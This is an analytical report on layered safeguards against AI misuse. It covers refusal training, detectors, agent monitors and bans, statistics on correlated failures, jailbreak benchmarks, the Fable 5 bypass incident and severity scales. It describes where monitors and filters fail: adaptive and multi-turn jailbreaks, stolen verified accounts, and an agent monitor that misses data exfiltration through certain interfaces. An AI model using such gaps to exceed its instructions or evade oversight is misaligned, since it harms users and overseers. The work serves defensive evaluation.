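
Developers combine detectors with trained refusal, limits on access and account bans because each can stop some misuse that the others miss. A ban makes it harder for a user to ask more questions, but it doesn't take back answers the user has already received.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What it can catch that the others may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
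| Trained refusal | As the model answers | Harmful requests on subjects the detectors don't cover |
| Real-time detectors | Before or during the answer | Harmful answers that a jailbreak gets out of the model |
| Analysis of stored traffic | Afterwards | A harmful project split over many ordinary-looking conversations |
| Account restrictions and bans | After serious or repeated flags | Further attempts by the same user |
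| Access limits | Before the first request | Misuse that looks exactly like legitimate expert work |

### The safeguards around GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. For biology, it kept this training separate from the training of its detectors, so that the model and the detectors would be less likely to make the same mistakes. This removes one cause of shared failure, but others remain.

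The company also trained Astra to follow a stricter refusal policy, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky. Under this policy, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally answer. An account's history can therefore change Astra's answers as well as the detector's threshold.

While Astra writes, activation classifiers detect internal patterns that tend to come before harmful content. When they detect one, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it was a false alarm, the user gets the rest of the answer after a short wait. OpenAI introduced these classifiers with GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra, and uses them only where the risk is higher.

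All conversations pass through a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier checks whether the subject is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If so, a language model trained to apply safety rules classifies the type of threat the answer poses, if any, and blocks the answer if it is high-risk.

This monitor is deliberately stricter than the model. For example, it restricts help with troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus, even where the model's training would allow an answer. For such requests, the monitor is the only safeguard acting on the answer itself, because the model wouldn't refuse. Some of a system's layers may therefore offer no protection against a particular request.

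Another monitor checks for harm that the user didn't ask for. When Astra works as an agent, this monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that Astra is exceeding its instructions, such as by sending private data somewhere without permission. The monitor can pause or end the task, but it runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may happen first. OpenAI also doesn't apply it in one of its older programming interfaces, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. Some requests through a newer interface carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can't connect them into one task or pause that task.

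### Catching patterns and limiting attempts

Real-time checks are weakest against a user who spreads a project over many conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), automated systems also search for unsafe patterns that no single moment would reveal. In its plans for Astra, the company considered attackers who combine permitted steps across several accounts and products. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that it is difficult to find such attackers without flagging legitimate researchers or intruding on users' privacy.

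When there is enough evidence of misuse on an account, OpenAI may review the account automatically or by hand. The company can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for verified access, or ban the user. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their customers' requests, so that OpenAI can act against one customer without cutting off everyone who uses the same product.

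Bans help even though they come late, because most attackers need many attempts. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 gets past both the model and the detectors. A user who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, but a ban after 20 attempts would reduce that to 2%. Attempts that the detectors block still count towards a ban. But an attacker with 50 accounts can still make 1,000 attempts, unless the operator can link the accounts.

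In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting past one safeguard, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help. This argument is reasonable when a novice has to return to the chatbot each time an experiment fails. It is weaker for cyberattacks, where an agent might complete many steps in a single task before anyone reviews the account.

### When verified access replaces other safeguards

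Access limits differ from the other safeguards because some of those safeguards are switched off for users who pass the check. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders, Astra completed 92% of tasks that required a sample exploit to prove a vulnerability was real, compared with 2.4% under the standard safeguards. On tasks that simulated authorized attacks, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. In a separate test that included cyber requests outside the programme's scope, Astra fully completed only 3.5%, so OpenAI had not removed every restriction.

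Someone who steals a Daybreak Blue account therefore gets past much of the system at once. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra login security and continues to monitor them. A higher tier gives approved users models trained for security work, according to *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*.

Anthropic's Red Team Access has the same weakness, but the two companies otherwise arrange similar layers differently. Anthropic's public Fable 5 and restricted Mythos 5 differ in the classifiers around them, while OpenAI also changes the model's own behavior by applying the stricter refusal policy to risky accounts. Anthropic's apps switch to a fallback model automatically, but with GPT-5.6, OpenAI let users of ChatGPT and its coding product Codex choose whether to retry on a less capable model.

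Anthropic can change a classifier without changing the model, but this leaves fewer layers of protection if someone misuses a Mythos 5 user's access. OpenAI's approach adds protection inside the model, but only if the company identifies the risky account in time.

### How much a second layer adds

For two layers that judge the same input, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of attacks that get past each of them. Let ρ be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same attacks. The share that gets past both is

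joint breach rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two layers each let through 10% of attacks and fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. If the correlation between their failures is 0.5, that share rises by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5 percentage points, to 5.5%.

The second layer is still useful because it reduces the share of attacks that succeed from 10% to 5.5%. It stops 90% of attacks overall, but only 45% of those that get past the first layer. An operator who multiplied the two layers' miss rates would expect only 1% of attacks to succeed.

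Even a weak correlation between the layers' failures matters when both layers are strong. If each layer lets through 1% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.01% of attacks get past both. A correlation of 0.1 raises that to 0.11%, about eleven times as many.

The correlation can also be low when one layer adds nothing. Suppose one layer lets through 10% of attacks and the other 1%, and every attack that gets past the stronger layer also gets past the weaker one. Together they let through 1%, the same as the stronger layer alone, but ρ is only about 0.3. It can't be higher at these rates, because the weaker layer lets through many attacks that the stronger one stops.

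### Three questions about seven safeguards

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set out to measure how much the failures of different safeguards overlap. They write that nobody had measured this for any pair of safeguards on language models, although Cunningham and colleagues had already compared the scores of a probe and a classifier.

The researchers used two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, and 100 harmful requests. They ran two automated searches, three times each, for prompts that would get harmful answers. Both searches adjusted their prompts to the safeguard being tested. The first tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, and the second tried 24. The table gives the share of attempts that ended in a harmful answer from Vicuna.

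| Safeguard | How it works | First search | Second search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly check | Blocks text with unusual surface patterns | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations from an early layer | 75% | 21% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations from a middle layer | 73% | 21% |
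| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds standing instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | Classifies requests and answers with a separate model | 3% | 19% |

The researchers distinguish three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Can an attacker get past each safeguard on the same harmful requests, using a different prompt for each?
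- Does the same prompt get past both safeguards?
- How often does an attacker succeed against the whole system?

A thief may be able to open a suitcase whether it has a key lock or a combination lock, but need a different tool for each. If the suitcase has both locks, the thief needs both tools. Similarly, an attacker may be able to get past each safeguard separately without having a single attack that works against each one. The joint formula concerns whether the same attack works against each safeguard separately. Whether an attacker can get past the safeguards when they are used together is a third question. The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others, partly because one safeguard may change what the next one receives.

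### Comparing safeguards with two runs of the same attack

For the first question, Alotaibi and Ahmed needed to know how much correlation to expect without safeguards, so they compared separate runs of the same search against unguarded Vicuna. The runs differed by chance but tended to succeed on the same requests. The correlation averaged 0.62 across three comparisons, with a range of 0.564 to 0.658.

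This control matters because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Suppose a fifth of the requests are easy, and two layers each independently miss half of those and catch everything else. Each layer lets through 10% of all requests, and 5% get past both, so the layers' misses have a correlation of 0.44. This correlation arises because both layers miss only easy requests.

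Five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had correlations above 0.62, but the highest exceeded it by only 0.026, well within the variation among the control runs. The researchers therefore found no pair that failed together more than two runs against the unguarded model did. The 15 pairs without the guard model had an average correlation of 0.585, which fell to 0.171 after the researchers accounted for how often unguarded Vicuna answered each request.

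The six pairs that included the guard model had much lower correlations, between 0.014 and 0.110. The guard blocked nearly everything in the first search, so it had few failures that could overlap with those of the other safeguards.

None of this shows that the safeguards are independent. A correlation of 0.62 is far from zero, and an attacker benefits from shared failures whatever causes them. The control only means that the researchers can't attribute those failures to a particular pair of mechanisms.

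In the test for the second question, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts from one set of runs. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so their correlation was exactly 1. The token-anomaly check blocked 7 and the middle-layer probe 30, while the guard model blocked 786. Two safeguards that block nothing would also match the control. Because four of the seven safeguards blocked few or no prompts, the study offers little evidence about whether effective safeguards have the same weaknesses.

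### A good probe that stopped no attacks

The middle-layer probe did well on ordinary test prompts, with an AUROC of 0.93 (guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1). It blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form, but none of the 300 prompts from the first search against it on Vicuna, because the search had found wordings that scored below the probe's threshold.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a probe of the same kind blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts on Llama-2. Without the probe, the model had answered only one of those 48 harmfully. A high block rate can therefore add very little protection, as GradSafe's results on Llama-3 also showed.

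The guard model let through 3% of attempts in the first attacker's search and 19% in the second's, even though the second tried a thirtieth as many prompts. The second search succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguard, so the guard made little measurable difference against it. The refusal-priming prompt had no effect on the first search but let through the smallest share of attempts in the second. If an operator had tested with only one search, their choice of safeguard would have depended on which search they used.

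### The assembled system

For the third question, Alotaibi and Ahmed used the first search to attack all seven safeguards together. The search succeeded on 2.3% of attempts, compared with 3.0% against the guard model alone. That difference is too small to show that the other six added any protection.

Without the guard, the remaining six safeguards together let through 57% of requests, compared with 65% for the strongest of them alone. This was worse than separate tests had suggested. When the researchers attacked the six one at a time, 47% of requests got past every one of them. The researchers also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

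They attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the search may explain much of it. Two runs against unguarded Vicuna each succeed on about 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, so by the joint formula both would succeed on about 67%. Treating the runs as two separate layers would therefore predict a breach rate about 7 points too low, even though the model has no safeguards. The gaps for the four tested pairs were similar, at 6.7 to 8.7 points. Whatever the cause, combining results from separate attacks made the system look safer than it was.

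Production systems could do much better or worse than those in the study. Both models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters. The study covers only single requests, not account bans or patterns across conversations. Anthropic's probe for Claude Sonnet 4 had more elaborate training and let through only about 1.4% of attacks from human testers. But Anthropic's test used a fixed set of past attacks, while the searches in this study adapted to each safeguard. The searches could also check candidates directly against the filters and probes, which an outside attacker usually can't do.

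Grading adds more uncertainty. In a sample weighted towards difficult cases, one of the researchers labelled 494 answers as harmful, while the automatic grader labelled 402. Replacing the automatic labels with the researcher's did not change the conclusion about pairs.

The method also needs safeguards that fail fairly often. On Llama-2, even without any safeguard, the first search succeeded on only about 15% of requests, and the control correlations ranged from 0.171 to 0.504. Alotaibi and Ahmed concluded that the comparison was too imprecise to be useful on this model. Measuring the correlation between two strong production safeguards would require many more attacks, because so few would get past either one.

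### How false refusals add up

If any one layer of safeguards can block a request, the system misses fewer attacks but makes more false refusals. Requiring two layers to agree has the opposite effect. OpenAI uses both arrangements. The second stage of its monitor has to confirm a flag from the first, but the monitor and the model's trained refusals can each withhold an answer on their own.

Suppose each of *n* layers can refuse on its own, and their false refusals are independent. If layer *k* wrongly refuses a share *f*ₖ of harmless requests, the whole system refuses

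1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*ₙ).

Five layers that each wrongly refuse 1% of harmless users would together refuse about 4.9% of them if their errors were independent. If every layer refused the same users, the total would stay at 1%. Correlation between layers therefore helps harmless users, but it also helps attackers.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested Vicuna on 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. It refused 8% with no safeguards and between 8% and 39% with one safeguard at a time. Sixty percent of the prompts were refused by at least one of the seven configurations, so the full system was predicted to refuse the same share. It refused 83%.

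No safeguard had refused any of the extra 23 prompts when used alone. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes separately. The formula above leaves out these effects because it assumes that each safeguard makes the same decision in the full system as it does alone.

On another set of 400 harmless prompts chosen to provoke needless refusals, the full system refused 398. The refusal-priming prompt alone caused 86% to fail, so the combination is particularly crude. Ordinary users would also ask fewer questions that resemble harmful ones. The exact rates are therefore unlikely to apply to a commercial service, but interactions between layers could still matter there.

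Figures for Astra suggest a smaller increase. In OpenAI's biology tests of trained refusal alone, the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.2% for Astra. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested both models with safeguards and found that refusals rose from 1% to 4.7% for harmless requests and from 66.2% to 82.9% for requests it thought the models should decline. The two tests used different prompts, so subtracting one result from the other wouldn't isolate the detectors' effect.

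Safeguards have more chances to interrupt a long task. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI had already reported that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. That increase alone doesn't measure how much of the blocked activity was harmful.

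### What a safety argument has to measure

Multiplying the separate failure rates of a model and a detector can underestimate how many attacks get past both, because the model may fail on the same attacks the detector misses. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 5% of attacks and the detector misses 2%. Multiplying gives 0.1%, but if the model failed on every attack the detector missed, the joint rate would be 2%, which is 20 times as high. Without a test of both together, 2% is the lowest upper limit a developer can claim, even if the two separate tests used the same attacks.

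The developer can't assume that the layers fail independently just because they use different methods, come from different companies or were trained separately. It has to test each detector on attacks that have already succeeded against the model.

Testers also have to attack the complete system, with every layer in the order users will face. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this can reveal weaknesses even when each component works correctly alone. The guard model's results are a reason to use more than one kind of attacker and to report the breach rate for each separately, since an average could hide a weakness that one of them exploits every time.

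The complete system needs a separate test for false refusals. The sample should include ordinary traffic and enough requests from biologists and security engineers to measure their refusal rates separately. If an added layer stops few additional attacks, these results show whether it causes too many false refusals to justify that small benefit.

Bans and later analysis are best judged by how much help an attacker gets before the operator acts, including help spread over several accounts. A system that bans every attacker within a day may still be inadequate if one answer is enough to cause serious harm. The developer also has to check which layers operate in each product. If a monitor can't connect the steps of a task sent through a particular programming interface, the developer can't cite that monitor as a safeguard against such tasks in the safety argument for that interface.

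## Testing the safeguards under attack and rating what gets through

If a developer runs a few thousand known jailbreak prompts against the complete system and reports how many succeed, the result will usually make the system look safer than it is. The developer may have trained the detector on the same prompts or similar ones. The prompts also stay the same when they fail, whereas a real attacker would try something else. That is why the middle-layer probe in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study could block most plain harmful requests but none of the prompts that a search had adapted to evade it.

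Fixed sets are still useful for comparing two versions of a system or checking that an old weakness hasn't come back. To learn how well the system will resist people who want to break it, the developer has to let testers adapt their attacks, and then say exactly what those testers could do.

### What a test report has to state

A report that testers found no universal jailbreak means little unless it also describes the testers. People who know how the detector works, or who can tell when it has fired, will improve their attempts faster than people who see only a refusal. The report should state what the testers knew, how many hours they worked, how many attempts they made, how much they spent and whether they could use automated searches.

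The effort an attack takes is worth reporting even when every attack eventually succeeds, because the success rate alone can hide improvements in the safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about universal jailbreaks, Davies reported a 100% success rate across all the systems tested, but the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months.

The report also has to define a successful attack. Some tests count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others require detailed answers to most of a set of dangerous questions, so the same attack can succeed in one test and fail in another. Because a language model usually grades the answers, readers need to know how often its grades differ from those of human experts.

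Testers should also send the same attacks to a version of the model without safeguards, called a helpful-only model. If that version gives no useful answer either, the attack's failure isn't evidence that the safeguards work. When Anthropic replayed attacks that had been made on its first classifiers, most of the attacks failed even against the helpful-only model.

### What 300 failed attacks can prove

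Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.01, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than about 1%. A good approximation for *n* failed attempts is

upper limit on the success rate ≈ 3 / *n*.

A 1% success rate would not be reassuring, because someone who made another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. To lower the upper limit on that rate to 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attempts with no successes.

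Attempts are also rarely independent. If the 300 prompts are ten versions of each of 30 ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect made only 30 attempts, and the limit is about 10%.

The limit applies only to attempts of the kind the testers made, so a different kind of attack could succeed more often.

### Known attacks on four models

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, compared the flagship models of four companies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers combined 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester chose the other 500.

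The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They first tried every attack on eight requests per field and dropped it from any field where it succeeded on fewer than half. They screened the remaining attacks a second time, then tested them on all 72 requests in the field. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one or more fields.

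| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Average cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Fewer than 2% of the random attacks were universal against Gemini, compared with 46% of the experienced tester's. Random search alone would therefore have badly understated what a skilled person could do.

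The costs in the table are FAR.AI's total spending on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one, but must confirm that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues estimated the cost for such an attacker, counting near-duplicates as less than a full discovery, at $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the field. These ranges leave out biology, where their calculation yielded no universal jailbreak against either model. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that both models broke for under $300, which is true only of the first calculation. Both calculations assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software.

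The summary also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok in every field. The paper doesn't support this, because an attack needed to be universal in only one field to count, and none was universal in biology against Grok 4.5.

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. The reasoning is the same as in the example of 300 failures. None of 1,000 random attacks succeeded, so up to about 0.3% of such attacks could still be universal. The components allow more than 100 million combinations, so roughly 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain. At that rate, an attacker using the same random search would spend $14,000 on average to find one. Someone with a better method might spend much less.

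### Mistakes by the grader

FAR.AI used GPT-5.4-mini to score each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. To check its scores, members of FAR.AI's own testing team labelled 600 answers, then rechecked those where their labels differed from the model's. The model had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and had missed 23.6% of the real successes.

If the same error rates applied throughout, the grader would miss so many successes that an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to meet the 75% requirement. The true numbers of universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably higher than those in the table.

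For the two stronger models, the grader could have missed the only successful jailbreaks. The sample included answers from two earlier models by the same companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none of those answers counted as a genuine jailbreak after the second look, so the sample can't show how often the grader would miss one.

The researchers also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. They expect this to matter little for the comparison, because the gap between the models was so large and because jailbreaks now seem to reduce capable models' abilities only slightly.

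### Requests stopped before the model answered

Timm and colleagues also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak and recorded how often the system rejected it before the model wrote anything. Such a rejection suggests that a separate filter stopped the request. Fable 5's system rejected the 180 most technical requests this way every time. The results for the two weaker models varied by field, and the table shows them beside the second estimate of the cost of a universal jailbreak.

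| Field | Gemini 3.1 Pro: rejected in advance | Gemini: cost | Grok 4.5: rejected in advance | Grok: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical | 2.8% | $307 | 38.9% | $102 |
| Biological | 97.2% | Over $14,200 | 80.6% | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 2.8% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Biology is the only field where both systems rejected most plain requests in advance, and the only one where the attacks behind these estimates produced no universal jailbreak. We would expect this if detectors provided much of the protection.

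The pattern is only suggestive, though. Grok's system rejected more than a third of the chemical requests, yet chemistry was its cheapest field to break. GPT-5.6 Sol's system rejected only 2.8% of the chemical requests in advance, but no attack on it was universal in that field. The model's trained refusals and the monitors that check its answers presumably stopped the rest.

Even without a jailbreak, Grok gave a harmful answer to 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once in ten tries. Fable 5 answered none of them, and Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each.

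FAR.AI has used its attacks to set a minimum standard that it thinks every leading model should meet. A model that fails lacks defences that competitors already use. The standard only covers attacks that were easy to find, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to others.

### Attackers who adapt during a conversation

FAR.AI's attacks used a single message, sometimes with follow-up messages written in advance. Cisco, a networking and security company, tested models against attackers who could respond to the models' replies. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared 30,090 single prompts with 6,986 multi-turn attacks on 15 models, which did not include Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives attack success rates for six of the 15 models, some as reported by SiliconANGLE (2026).

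| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Most of these models did far worse over several turns, so a low score on single prompts is weak evidence of safety. Nova 2 Lite's score, however, was lower over several turns than on single prompts, which suggests that the two tests differed in more than the number of turns. An attacker with several turns can always stop after the first, so with the same requests and equally good attacks, the multi-turn score could never be the lower one.

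Settings also had a large effect. Turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of attacks over several turns by 45 percentage points. A test result therefore applies to a model in a particular configuration, which a customer may not be using.

Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and standing instructions that a finished product would have. Their prompts covered many subjects, and the models' weakest areas on single prompts included hate speech, profanity and specialized advice. The 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore doesn't measure the chance that someone using Claude could get help with a weapon.

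In July, Cisco researchers reportedly got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Constantin reported this under a headline saying that attack success rates "hit 88%". That figure matches Grok's result in the May study, which covered all subjects, so it shouldn't be read as a success rate for biological weapons. Getting some information on the subject is also much easier than getting reliable instructions.

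### Experts against the best-defended models

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol, but experts working for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, did. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns.

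Penligent, a security company, reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol also describes universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of UK AISI's pre-launch testing. Some took only hours to develop. The jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making the model less capable. OpenAI says it reproduced the attacks and took measures against them before release, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

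Anthropic's systems have had such failures too. In 2025, UK AISI tested biological safeguards with both companies and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

These results can all be true because the attackers had different resources. FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adjust to a system's responses, including the method that UK AISI announced in February. UK AISI's experts could develop new attacks, and they may have had information or access that ordinary users lack. The systems had also changed between tests. By the time FAR.AI tested the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had dealt with the attacks UK AISI reported.

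The results suggest that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are well protected against someone who copies and combines known attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol was not well protected against experts with hours to spend, and Fable 5 may not be either. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the easier test in every field except possibly biology, so harder tests would probably find more failures.

The ranking of models can change completely with the type of attack. In December, Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests the security of AI systems, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, one of which measures resistance to prompt injections hidden in material the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 models did best on that benchmark, with attackers succeeding against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google may have improved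 its safeguards since Gemini 3.1 Pro, but resisting instructions hidden in a web page also differs from refusing a user who wants a weapon. The tracker's results also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It also does private evaluations for AI companies, and it developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear in the results. One of Nvidia's models did worst on prompt injection, so working with Nvidia evidently didn't stop Gray Swan from publishing a bad result for it.

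### The bypass that took Fable 5 offline

Soon after Fable 5's launch on 9 June 2026, Amazon researchers got it to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. It also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. This was the most consequential bypass of 2026, though it may also have been one of the least dangerous.

After learning of Amazon's report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 12 June. The controls required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

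Anthropic then tested whether Fable 5 had given the researchers anything they couldn't have got elsewhere. It reported that weaker models, such as Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. It also reported that all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safety margin blocked as a precaution.

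It nevertheless trained the new classifier, which it says stops the reported technique over 99% of the time. The classifier also causes more false alarms for programmers. On 26 June the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Much of this account comes from Anthropic itself. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, attributes both the assessment of the bypass and the 99% figure to the company. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Its summary of their view leaves out what they tried.

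The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the particular answers in Amazon's report did little harm, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could get the model to do. To find out, testers would have to use it on flaws that only Fable 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but it doesn't describe such a test.

Like any fixed test, the one behind the 99% figure doesn't account for attackers who change their technique. Anthropic also doesn't say how many attempts the test included or how much they varied. Even without changing technique, an attacker who keeps repeating one that works 1% of the time will probably get through, although Anthropic says the resulting answers may not be detailed enough to help.

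FAR.AI's test in mid-July is a partial outside check. Its attacks included cyber requests, and none was universal against the restored Fable 5. But FAR.AI was looking for attacks that worked on most requests in a field, so its result is only weak evidence about narrow bypasses like Amazon's.

### Scoring how serious a bypass is

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious Amazon's finding was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak's total score depends on how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. That score gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times as serious as the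 one below.

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. For other jailbreaks, assessors may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the problem.

The draft illustrates the first rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

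The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar scale in November 2026. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes it as a common method for rating attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. The scale rates four dimensions from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity and the other two measure likelihood.

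Consider a hypothetical bypass that gets a model to look for security flaws in the software behind online shops.

| Dimension | What 0 means | What 3 means | The hypothetical bypass | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable as the model without safeguards | Finds a few flaws that free tools miss | 1 |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber task, with no redesign | Works on most shops, but only for finding flaws | 1 |
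| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can set off an automated task with little effort | A novice can use it | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | Testers spent a fortune finding it and told only the developer | 0 |

The bypass scores 2 for severity and 3 for likelihood, a total of 5 out of 12. The two scores of 1 are judgement calls, and another assessor might choose 2. If someone posts the bypass online, ease of discovery rises to 3 and the total to 8, although the model hasn't changed. If a free tool becomes able to find the same flaws, the capability gain falls to 0. The Forum treats capability gain as the most important dimension, so the bypass would then hardly matter on its scale. The developer should still deal with it through ordinary procedures.

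Adding up the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk by a similar amount, as Anthropic's description of its levels suggests. Otherwise the total can mislead. A bypass that restores the model's full abilities across many tasks, but takes an expert and a lot of money to find and use, scores 3, 3, 0 and 0. One that gives slightly better help with a couple of related tasks, and is fairly easy to find and use, might score 1, 1, 2 and 2. Both total 6, but a hostile government could afford the first and do far more damage with it. Developers should publish the four scores along with the total.

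Measuring capability gain against other available models can also weaken companies' incentive to fix their safeguards. If Grok 4.5 will help with a cyberattack for $200, a bypass of Fable 5 that gives the same help adds little and scores low. That score fairly reflects the extra risk from one bypass. But if every company's safeguards can be bypassed, each bypass will look minor because of the others, and no company will have much reason to fix its own safeguards first.

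By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score at or near zero for capability gain, even though it took Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. The government may have overreacted, and a shared scale might have prevented that. But Anthropic drafted this scale just after arguing that the bypass was minor, and developers benefit from low scores, so someone other than the affected company should assign them.

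### Reporting a jailbreak

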